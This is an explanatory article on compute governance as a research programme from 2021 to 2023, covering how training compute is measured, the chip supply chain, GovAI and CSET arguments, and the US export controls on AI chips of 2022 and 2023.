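# Compute governance as a research programme in AI policy organisations, 2021–2023

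## What training compute is, and who studied it before 2021

Compute governance is the use of chips, data centres and cloud services to observe, allocate or restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means computing power and the hardware that supplies it. Between 2021 and 2023, a small group of researchers argued that governments could oversee compute more easily than any other input to AI. Measures that came out of this work or ran alongside it include export controls on chips, registers of chip owners, inspection of the largest computations, identity checks on cloud customers, reporting requirements above a set amount of compute, and publicly funded computing for academics.

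Most of the researchers worked at a few institutes. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at the University of Oxford and is now an independent non-profit. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a younger American think tank that works only on AI. Epoch, now called Epoch AI, collects data on the inputs to AI models, especially compute. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in London, advises the British government on extreme risks.

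### Chips, clusters and training runs

The AI models at issue are neural networks. Each consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input, such as a sentence or an image, to produce an output. A training run is the search for good weights. The computer feeds examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

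Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most of the calculations do not depend on one another's results. An ordinary processor, or CPU, is poorly suited to it because it handles tasks largely in sequence. An AI chip does many calculations at once and uses low-precision numbers, which need fewer transistors. The most common kind is the graphics processor (GPU), which engineers first designed for drawing images on screens. In CSET's 2020 report *AI Chips*, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann wrote that AI chips are tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs. They calculated that a thousandfold advantage equals 26 years of ordinary progress in CPUs. The two AI chips that come up most in the policy debate are Nvidia's A100 and H100, which the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* dates to 2020 and 2022, respectively.

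Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, so developers link thousands of chips into a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system. Its chips usually sit close together, because communication over distance is less efficient. They are housed in a data centre, a building with the power supply, cooling and networking they need. According to an Epoch analysis cited in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, larger numbers of chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute, longer training runs for about 33 per cent and better chips for about 27 per cent.

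### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind computers use for fractions. FLOP is the total number of these operations in a computation, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. They differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour, but the similar spelling has caused a good deal of confusion. Rules about training runs normally concern FLOP, while rules about chips normally concern FLOP/s, since speed is a property of a chip.

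GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train. An H100 at full speed performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip gets through 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day. Dividing the first figure by the last gives about 3,630 chip-days: ten years for one H100, or less than four days for a thousand. (The H100 did not exist in 2020. It serves here as a yardstick, much as analysts now express a mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same capacity.)

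Real training runs take more chip time than the chips' rated speed implies, because no chip works at full speed throughout. Chips wait for data from memory and for other chips in the cluster to finish their share, and when a machine fails, the developers may have to repeat part of the run. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez usually assumed that a GPU delivers 33 per cent of its rated speed. On that assumption, GPT-3 would need about 11,000 H100-days. This figure excludes the trial runs that developers make before the main one.

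Amodei and Hernandez estimated the compute used in past training runs in two ways. Where a publication described the network in enough detail, they counted the operations for one example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed, the days of training and the assumed 33 per cent utilisation. For AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system trained on two graphics cards in five to six days, the first method gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the second gave 0.0058. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, which is what a modern H100 chip does at full speed, so one H100 could match AlexNet's training compute in about eight minutes. The close agreement between the two estimates matters for governance because it suggests that somebody who knows only the chips and the days can judge the size of a run without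 seeing the model. However, OpenAI claimed accuracy only within a factor of two or three, and it relied on details the developers had published.

Training compute is of interest to regulators because it gives some indication of how well the resulting model will perform. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, derived "scaling laws", which relate a language model's performance to the compute, data and number of weights that go into it. Lennart Heim, a GovAI researcher, lists both papers in a guide to the field, and writes in *Transformative AI and Compute* that the later one gave data a larger role. Sastry and colleagues write that the general performance of large language models "predictably improves" with compute, but note that some specialised systems have reached impressive abilities with far less of it. The relationship between compute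 and general performance also does not predict whether a model will have a particular dangerous skill.

### The supply chain

Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips but owns no factory to make them. Contract manufacturers make them, mainly the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The Congressional Research Service names only TSMC and Samsung as currently able to produce the top designs. A factory builds up the circuits on a disc of silicon layer by layer. For each layer, machines deposit a film, lithography machines project light through a patterned plate to mark out the circuit, and other machines etch the pattern and flatten the surface. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) reports that a chip often takes more than 1,000 steps and crosses borders 70 times or more before it reaches a customer. Heim notes that only one company,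 ASML in the Netherlands, can build the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips at scale. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy the finished chips in bulk, install them in data centres and rent them out to AI developers. The policy literature calls these companies compute providers.

### Research from 2018 to early 2021

Writers on AI policy in the 2010s mostly mentioned computing power in passing, as one reason the technology had begun to work. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tim Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, objected that this left out who makes the hardware, where it is and what kind it is. He expected specialised chips to spread inference to devices everywhere, while the most sophisticated training stayed in a small number of large facilities. He thought this might push regulators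 to place more duties on the companies that create models, since a flaw would be harder to repair once the model had left the data centre.

Hwang gathered figures showing how concentrated the industry was. Nvidia had 72.8 per cent of the GPU market in late 2017, and TSMC had 59 per cent of contract fabrication in 2016. He concluded that hardware is "more centralized, more able to be monitored" than software and data, and harder to keep out of a government's reach. He named export controls and industrial policy as the likely tools. He also doubted that the opportunity would last, because new methods might let machines learn from fewer examples and so need less computing. Worry about access to chips might itself speed up the search for such methods. Hwang anticipated the core of the later argument and one of the main objections to it, but he did not design a monitoring scheme.

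Two months later, Amodei and Hernandez reported in an OpenAI post that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. They noted that doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced only a sevenfold increase over the same period. The growth came mainly from developers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Amodei and Hernandez called compute "unusually quantifiable" compared with algorithms and data, which are hard to track. They made the modest recommendation that governments consider increasing funding for academic research, because some of it was becoming too expensive for universities.

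Within weeks of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that if compute kept growing at this pace, experiments would soon cost more than anyone could pay. The post had acknowledged that cost would eventually limit growth, but it estimated that the hardware behind the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Later data partly supported both views. A count that ran to mid-2021 gave a doubling time of about six months, or roughly fourfold growth a year, which was slower than the tenfold growth OpenAI had found but still far faster than chips improve.

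*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report whose authors included Miles Brundage, grew out of a workshop in April 2019. Companies were publishing ethical principles, but nobody outside could check whether the companies followed them. The report collected mechanisms that would let developers prove claims about their own conduct, and three of these mechanisms concerned hardware.

One proposal was to build security features into AI chips. Ordinary processors already had "secure enclaves", isolated areas that protect data and programs even from an intruder who controls the rest of the machine, but specialised AI chips did not. Enclaves could be combined with remote attestation, in which a chip signs a cryptographic statement about itself that a distant party can check. Together, these features might guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip. According to the report, however,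 designers would have to pay for them again with every new chip.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also proposed that one or more AI companies account for the compute of a single project in great detail, to test whether a common standard was feasible. An auditor who knew an organisation's total capacity could then notice that it exceeded what the project had used, and ask where the rest had gone. The paper did not ask for comprehensive reporting from everyone because of practical difficulties in counting compute. For example, an operation on 8-bit numbers and one on 64-bit numbers each count as one operation, but they make different demands on the hardware.

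The report's remaining proposal was public funding for academic computing, so that researchers with no financial stake could scrutinise commercial systems by replicating and testing them, which they could not do without the hardware. The report also called cloud providers a promising place to intervene, since each serves many customers and some already ran know-your-customer checks, the identity checks used in banking.

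*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* described many of the tools that appeared in the proposals of 2023, but mostly as ways for developers to get others to believe their claims. A regulator must also deal with developers who would rather hide something, so the chips, the measurements and the cloud company's records have to be reliable even if whoever supplies them tries to falsify them. That is a much harder engineering problem, and the report did not claim to have solved it.

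CSET was concerned about China. In its report on AI chips, Khan and Mann started from the premise that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets for controls, which leaves hardware as the remaining target. They then argued that a country could not make up for old chips by buying more of them. Training a leading system already cost up to $100 million on the best hardware, and older AI chips would raise costs at least tenfold, largely because of the electricity they consume.

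In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) noted that China was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories that ran on equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Without that equipment, they wrote, China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain advanced factories for the foreseeable future. China would then have to keep importing its best chips, and Khan and Flynn wanted this dependence because it would let democracies refuse chips to particular users and for particular purposes. The survey by Khan and colleagues in January 2021 supported the claim with 2019 data. Measured by the location of company headquarters, American firms contributed 39 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, firms in allied countries and regions 53 per cent, and Chinese firms 6 per cent.

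*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) recommended that the United States and its allies deny China advanced lithography machines, including the older immersion type as well as ASML's newest, along with certain materials and software. The effect would depend on which manufacturing generations the ban covered. The industry names these generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. Khan estimated that a ban on tools for 28 nanometres and below would confine new Chinese factories to chips that cost 13 times as much as the 5-nanometre state of the art. If the ban began at 5 nanometres, their chips would cost less than twice as much.

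The plan depended on two judgements that could prove wrong. Khan expected China to need at least a decade to build commercial versions of ASML's newest machines, if it ever could, though he allowed that a surprise was possible. He also thought the controls would work only if all the producing countries joined in, because broad controls by the United States alone would send customers to foreign suppliers and damage American firms. For chips, he proposed restricting sales, and large purchases of cloud computing, for uses such as military AI, nuclear weapons design and surveillance, while letting civilian exports to China continue. The US controls of October 2022 may have owed something to CSET's work, but they did not preserve this distinction for the most advanced AI chips.

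## The argument of 2021–2022 that compute is the most governable input to AI

CSET's researchers had treated chips mainly as leverage over China. In June 2021, two members of GovAI argued more broadly that compute was a good place to govern AI in general. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) lists eighteen topics that people around the institute hoped somebody would take up. The first fourteen cover other subjects, such as the influence of nuclear strategists in the early Cold War and the prospects for mind-reading technology. Markus Anderljung wrote the last four, which are about compute.

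He argued briefly that powerful AI systems would probably need enormous amounts of compute, especially if the "scaling hypothesis" was right that neural networks keep improving as developers make them larger and train them on more data. He also argued that compute would be easier to govern than talent, ideas and data, because it consumes energy, takes up space and comes from a very concentrated supply chain. He cited CSET's survey of the supply chain, an unpublished manuscript by Shahar Avin of Cambridge and a forthcoming one by Miles Brundage. Only the survey was in print, so readers had to take much of the argument on trust.

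Most of the remaining items on the list are questions, such as why a government should give academics who lack compute the compute itself instead of money, and whether cloud companies should take more responsibility for what their customers run. Avin had suggested a sliding scale, with more checks for users with access to more compute. Large users would have to report what they were doing, false reports would be illegal, and a regulator would make spot checks. Anderljung wanted to start with small, clear cases, and he expected some customers to move elsewhere. Amazon had stopped hosting the social network Parler in early 2021, after people used it to organise the storming of the US Capitol, and Parler was back online with another host about a month later. Anderljung took this as a reason to seek global coordination. The comparison probably overstates the risk of customers moving, since a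 social network runs on ordinary servers, while a large training run needs thousands of linked AI chips, which few hosts can offer.

Anderljung summarised CSET's advice on China as preserving the bottleneck in chip production and then using it, and he had doubts about using it. He thought most of the value lay in mutual dependence between the United States and China and in being able to see where the chips went. He guessed that American officials would find it very hard not to overuse the bottleneck, and that overuse would force China to invest heavily in its own chip industry. He also said compute governance would not be enough if small amounts of compute could do great harm, if people could train models on scattered machines that nobody could trace, or if most of the harm came from governments that made their own chips.

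Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer who had worked on fitting machine learning onto small devices, took up the subject within months. During a 2021 summer fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, he spent roughly 300 hours on "Transformative AI and Compute", a four-part series that he posted online that autumn. ("Transformative AI" usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.) Ashwin Acharya of CSET and Michael Andregg of Fathom Radiant, a hardware company, mentored him. Heim reviewed the literature, added new data on training runs and considered how compute could help predict when such AI might arrive. He described the work as a research trial to test his interest in the topic and fit for it, and he was more confident about the engineering than about what the trends meant for AI progress.

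Heim discussed governance in the third part, *Compute governance and conclusions* (2021). He adopted Anderljung and Carlier's list of features that made compute governable and stressed, as OpenAI had in 2018, how easy compute is to quantify. He expected publicly funded AI groups to start spending on equipment as physics laboratories do, or fall behind. He also thought it "somewhat likely" that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly and might classify it as weapons within the next decades. The harsher export restrictions came within a year. Heim also complained that research on compute trends drew on a small set of papers and very little data. By early 2022 he had co-authored a much larger dataset and joined GovAI, where he later led the work on compute governance.

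### Measuring the growth of training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022, about three times as many as any earlier collection. OpenAI had based its 2018 trend on 15 systems. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and have some mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations. Recent systems had not had time to collect citations, so the team used its judgement to choose those from 2020 onwards. Where a publication did not give the training compute, the team estimated it with the two methods OpenAI had used. They counted only the final training run.

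They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute over time and read the doubling time off its slope.

| Period and type of system | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010–2022, regular scale | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3–9.0 |
| Late 2015–2022, large scale | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 |

The first row roughly matches Moore's law. Growth sped up around 2010, when researchers began to train deep neural networks on graphics processors. In late 2015 a few companies started to train models with 10 to 100 times more compute than the existing trend predicted, beginning with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Sevilla and colleagues treat these models as a separate trend, which starts higher and seems to rise more slowly.

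To calculate the intervals, the team resampled the data 1,000 times, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between a half and two, because different estimation methods disagreed by about that much. The intervals do not account for bias in the choice of systems. The dataset favours work published in English with enough detail to estimate compute, and it leaves out models that companies keep secret. The division into regular and large-scale models is also uncertain. The researchers first picked out the large models by eye, then chose a statistical cut-off that reproduced their picks. Other cut-offs gave similar doubling times, between 10.3 and 11.6 months for large models since 2016, but the researchers say they are not confident in the distinction itself. The data could also be read as a single trend that slowed after 2017.

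These numbers matter to a regulator because chips have improved much more slowly. According to Sastry and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years. A doubling time of 5.7 months multiplies compute by about 18 over two years, so spending on a typical milestone run must have risen about ninefold. Compute for the large-scale models grew a little over fivefold in two years, which implies that spending rose by a factor of 2.7. On either figure, developers were using many more chips for each run, and fewer organisations could afford to keep up. The large-scale figure is more relevant because those are the models regulators worry about, but it comes from only 16 systems.

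### The premises and some hard cases

In outline, proponents argued that more compute makes AI systems more capable, and that governments can find, count and withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. They also noted that a handful of companies make the chips. They concluded that governments could influence who builds advanced AI, and what they build, by regulating chips. Sastry and eighteen co-authors gave the fullest statement of this argument in February 2024, and the early versions are easiest to judge against it.

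Sevilla and colleagues showed that compute had grown, but not that it caused the progress. Better evidence for that comes from scaling laws and the history of the field. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that simple methods that could use more computing power had repeatedly overtaken methods that relied on knowledge built in by researchers. Sastry and colleagues rely on both kinds of evidence, and admit that their focus on deep learning biases their analysis towards finding that compute is important. But scaling laws describe performance on the training task, such as predicting the next word, rather than particular skills. Some skills have seemed to appear suddenly as compute grew, though some researchers attribute part of the suddenness to tests that give no credit for nearly right answers.

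Small specialised models are the obvious hard case for governing AI through compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which outperformed people at the task after fewer than 10^23 operations of training, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. AlphaFold 2 is useful to biologists, but somebody could train a harmful biology model with just as little compute. A rule strict enough to cover a model of that size would also cover GPT-3, which used more than three times as much compute, and many harmless systems. The US executive order of October 2023 set a lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and AlphaFold 2 would have fallen under even that.

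In that summary, Heim and colleagues conclude that compute rules suit risks from a small number of compute-intensive models. This is a fair reading, but it concedes that the rules are less suited to many other AI risks.

Compute is a reasonable guide to ability among models of the same general kind, but a regulator needs other information to tell what kind a model is. GPT-3 took only about 1.5 times as much compute to train as AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that could do nothing except play Go. A regulator who saw only the size of the two training runs would have ranked them as near equals.

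The next premise is a comparison of compute with the other inputs. Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the resulting trained model, on four properties. One of these, excludability, is how easily someone can keep others from using an input or model.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
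| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, but they rest mostly on concrete reasons. Amazon had announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling. A building with that much power needs permits and is visible in satellite images. Whoever holds a chip can cut off a user's access, and only one customer can use it at a time. A published algorithm, by contrast, cannot be recalled, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. A regulator could use citations to track talent, but they measure ability badly, and civil liberties rightly limit what a government may do to researchers.

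Compute is "detectable" mainly in the sense that large data centres are easy to find. Most of them contain general-purpose machines, and satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a language model, answering users' questions or doing something else. To find out, a regulator needs the operator's cooperation or some technical means of checking. Developers might also learn to spread training over many sites, as Anderljung had worried in 2021, and then there would be no large data centre to detect.

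Once a thief or the developer itself has released a model's weights, controls on large clusters do little to stop small-scale use, because a single copy of the finished model may run on a few dozen chips. People can also alter the model's behaviour cheaply, including by removing its safety training. Very wide use would still need a lot of hardware (Amazon's cloud division estimated that inference made up 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload), so a regulator could notice somebody serving millions of customers much more easily than a small group with a stolen model.

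Sastry and colleagues use this case to support acting earlier. They argue that rules on deployment are not enough, and that governments must also watch development, if regulators cannot find every copy of a model and one copy could help design a pathogen whose recipe then spreads by itself.

The argument is sound within its limits, but it makes compute governance depend on information security. Overseeing a training run achieves little if someone steals the weights a month later, and it achieves nothing for models whose developers have already published the weights.

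The remaining premise, that few companies make the chips, was the best documented. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and below. Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs exceeded 90 per cent. New suppliers cannot appear quickly, because ASML's most advanced lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The premise is harder to apply to a state that builds its own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues mention the 7-nanometre chip that a Chinese manufacturer produced for Huawei's phones in 2023, and report the worry that export controls were speeding up China's progress towards independence. Others replied that China had been working towards this long before the controls. The controls could have sped up an effort that was already under way. The industry's concentration can change, and relying on it heavily to exclude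 a country gives that country a reason to develop its own suppliers. Anderljung had made the same point when he recommended using the bottleneck sparingly.

Together, the premises support the claim that compute is the most governable input to AI only for training large general-purpose models, and only while the leading chips come from a few firms in cooperative countries. Within those limits, it is hard to name a more governable input. Outside them, governments need other tools. Better methods also keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability.

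### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

An undated reading list by Heim had divided compute governance into monitoring, restricting and promoting access. Sastry and colleagues instead divided it by what a government might gain. Visibility is knowledge of who is developing and using advanced AI. Allocation means changing who has compute, and so which projects go ahead. Enforcement is the ability to stop or punish rule violations. Sastry and colleagues arrived at these categories by trial and error and say that the categories overlap. For example, a government that withholds chips from a company for breaking a rule is using both allocation and enforcement.

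A good deal of information for visibility is already available. Outside researchers estimate the compute behind well-known models from public sources. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much compute each customer uses and can rule out those who have used too little to train a leading model. An operator could also use network traffic to distinguish training from serving users without looking at the customer's data, at least if the customer was not trying to disguise the work. A cluster that serves users needs a constant internet connection, while one that is training usually reads data stored on site. More precise checks on what a chip has computed would need techniques that were still at the research stage.

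Subsidised computing for academics is a familiar way to allocate compute. A more radical one is a "compute reserve", through which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, then sell them or rent out time on them at a pace they chose. Sastry and colleagues imagine a review every six months. If AI was advancing faster than society could adapt, the reserve might release half of what buyers had ordered and hold the rest for at least another six months. Unlike a simple cap on production, this would preserve chipmakers' incentive to expand their factories. But the chips would lose value in storage, the extra demand would probably raise prices, and a few officials would control the speed of an entire technical field. Sastry and colleagues leave open whether anyone should have that power.

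The enforcement proposals are the most ambitious, and most of them would require changes to the hardware. A manufacturer could build chips that communicate at full speed only with a limited number of approved partners. An exporter could then sell them for smaller jobs without supplying the parts of a giant cluster. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) acknowledges that no such chips exist, though companies could develop them. Another proposal would have chips start a very large job only after several parties had signed it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. Under a third, chips would have to renew a digital licence periodically and would slow down or stop if it lapsed. This licensing mechanism would attract hackers, who could use it to shut down somebody else's data centre.

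Sastry and colleagues call enforcement through hardware "highly speculative", since nobody has shown that it would work or withstand attack, and they offer the ideas as directions for research. They judge the field uneven, with some measures already in pilot use and others waiting on fundamental work. Judging by their examples, the measures that governments could adopt soon relied on records that companies already kept, on money, or on control over who could buy a chip. Mechanisms on the chip itself that could distinguish a permitted use from a forbidden one were years off, yet these more precise tools were the ones that made compute governance sound acceptable. In 2024, a government that wanted to prevent a particular kind of training could still do little more than deny chips to whole companies or countries, including the people there who wanted them for harmless research.

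### How much agreement there was

Heim recommended the topic in 2021 partly for its feasibility and partly because people in AI governance seemed to know what they wanted from it. Researchers in most of the field disagreed even about intermediate goals, but Heim wrote that "there seems to be more of a consensus on what to do with compute". He meant restricting and regulating access for "less cautious actors". He added that the consensus did not extend to particular policies.

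Heim openly based this on his initial research and conversations with people in the field. The field was small. One of his mentors worked at CSET, which had already recommended controls on chip-making equipment, and the argument he was building on came from GovAI. When he and Sevilla's team published their dataset a few months later, they thanked Girish Sastry, Haydn Belfield, Markus Anderljung and Robert Trager, who all co-wrote the 2024 paper. People who talk regularly and share a concern about catastrophic risk tend to agree on goals. That does not make them wrong, but Heim had not surveyed anyone, and his account does not indicate that he had asked chip companies, Chinese researchers or civil-liberties groups.

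The wording of the goal also made it easy to agree on. Hardly anyone wants reckless developers to have more compute, but it is harder to decide who is reckless. For CSET, the actors to restrict included the Chinese state and companies working with its military. Avin's sliding scale would have applied to any large user, including American companies. Anderljung thought the US government might misuse the bottleneck. All of them could have accepted Heim's sentence while wanting quite different laws.

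The disagreement remained after the argument had matured. Sastry and colleagues state that they "vary significantly" in their views on which of their mechanisms, if any, would be desirable, and that no author necessarily endorses every claim in the paper. Several of them worked at OpenAI, a company that such rules would cover, and Heim and his co-authors told readers of their summary that it was healthy to be suspicious for this reason.

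## The US export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced the largest restriction on AI compute in this period. Companies would need a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and some of the machines that make them. BIS had no responsibility for AI safety, and its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), gives military and human-rights reasons for the restrictions. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to speed up military decisions, and was using AI to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". BIS also cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

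For most of these items, BIS adopted a presumption of denial, meaning officials refuse a licence unless the applicant makes an unusually good case. It promised case-by-case review for chipmaking equipment going to factories in China owned by American or allied companies. BIS expected about 1,700 extra applications a year, 1,600 of them for chips and computers.

### The chip test

A chip needed a licence if it met both of the rule's thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800, and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions and all connections except those to memory.

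Multiplying speed by the number of bits partly solved the counting problem that *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had raised, because operations on longer numbers counted for more. In BIS's example, 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second both score 4,800. Exporters had to use the highest speed the manufacturer advertised, but could exclude the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros in "sparse" data.

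Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. Its links carry 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 therefore exceeds the first limit by 4 per cent and meets the second exactly, which suggests that BIS designed the test to cover it.

Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which matched the A100's speed score of 4,992 but needed no licence because its links, at 400 gigabytes a second, were below the rule's limit. Nvidia then did the same with the H100, which scores about 15,800, and called the Chinese version the H800. Chinese companies could now buy a chip with more than three times the speed the rule set as its limit.

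In an interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim explained why BIS had included a limit on the speed of links between chips. He said that a limit on processing speed alone would cover gaming cards, and in five years might cover a MacBook. Link speed distinguishes chips for data centres, because large clusters depend on fast links. Heim guessed that the slower links would add 10 per cent, or perhaps 30 per cent, to the cost of training a leading system. He thought developers would happily pay that, and he wanted a penalty of tenfold or more.

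Heim also pointed out a flaw that would have grown over time. Controls on chips should become more effective each year, because an excluded developer needs twice as many old chips to match the newest ones after one doubling in performance, and 16 times as many after four. But this holds only if the chips available to the excluded country don't improve. Under the 2022 test, Nvidia could keep raising the speed of its chips for China as long as their links stayed below 600 gigabytes a second.

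Later evidence supports Heim's guess about the penalty. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers had written to work around the slow links between chips. This is only one case, and DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good, but it shows that a Chinese company could train a strong model despite the reduced bandwidth.

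### Factories, foreign chips, Americans and supercomputers

Chip limits would achieve little if China could make the same chips itself, so BIS also restricted chipmaking equipment. It added eleven kinds of machine for depositing metals such as cobalt and tungsten to its control list. A much broader rule required a licence for any item covered by US export rules, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it would help to make chips at a Chinese factory producing advanced ones. For processors, "advanced" meant the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and below, or any design with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those generations. For memory, it meant 18 nanometres or less for the working memory in computers (DRAM) and 128 layers or more for flash storage. Exporters of some goods also needed a licence if they did not know what the factory could make.

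American law does not normally apply to a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan. BIS applied its controls to such chips through the "foreign direct product" rule, which treats a foreign product as American for export purposes if it is made directly from certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment is made that way. TSMC uses American machines and design software, so any chip it makes that exceeds the limits needs a US licence if the seller knows it is going to China.

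BIS also required a Chinese company that designed an AI chip above the limits with American software to get a licence before sending the design abroad for manufacture. BIS justified this by saying that Chinese-designed chips had ended up in military projects. It also extended its controls to many more foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, a register of foreign bodies subject to special licence requirements. The 28 included the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii, several national supercomputing centres and the National University of Defense Technology.

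The rule also required "US persons", who include American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even if every item involved was foreign. Support included shipping equipment, arranging a shipment and servicing machines. An American engineer who repaired a Japanese machine in an advanced Chinese factory without a licence could break the law. The existing rules had applied mainly when people knew they were helping a weapons programme. BIS argued that China had deliberately mixed its civilian and military industries, a policy called military-civil fusion, and that outsiders could no longer tell civilian customers from military ones.

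Finally, BIS restricted chips and other listed items for any supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflop/s on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflop/s on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. By Nvidia's ratings, between about 5,000 and 10,000 A100s would reach this, depending on which of the chip's circuits one counts. The definition suits scientific machines better than AI clusters, which do most of their training with 16-bit numbers. Heim observed that an operator might avoid meeting the definition by spacing the machines further apart.

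### The revision of October 2023

A year later, BIS replaced the test. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, described one purpose: to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one. Exporters had also complained that the industry had no agreed meaning for an "operation". In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency agreed that the old measure was ambiguous and introduced "total processing performance". This is still speed multiplied by bit length, but with a fixed method of counting. (One of the agency's replies to commenters says that it "retains" the link parameter. The new limits do not contain one.)

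Under the new test, the controls cover a chip if it scores 4,800 or more, or if it scores 1,600 or more and has a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

The A100 shows why density matters. It scores 4,992 and has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. If Nvidia split the design into three smaller chips, each would score 1,664, far below 4,800, but would still need a licence. Each chip would also have a third of the area, so the density would still be 6.04. Splitting the design into four would avoid the licence requirement, since each chip would score only 1,248, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

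BIS added a lower tier for chips just below these limits. It begins at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. A company selling such a chip to China has to notify BIS first, and BIS can then demand a full licence application.

| Chip | Score | Link (GB/s) | Density | Licence for China, 2022 test | Licence for China, 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
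| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the revision. The chip falls just under the lower tier on both measures. Because the revision dropped the test of link speed, Nvidia could also restore the link to its full 900 gigabytes a second.

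BIS exempted chips not meant for data centres unless they scored 4,800 or more, but the rule still covered the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in *Balancing the Ledger* that some Chinese shops were soon asking $5,500 to $6,900 for one, about three times Nvidia's price. Heim had identified this problem in June, noting that consumer hardware keeps getting faster and eventually exceeds a fixed limit on speed.

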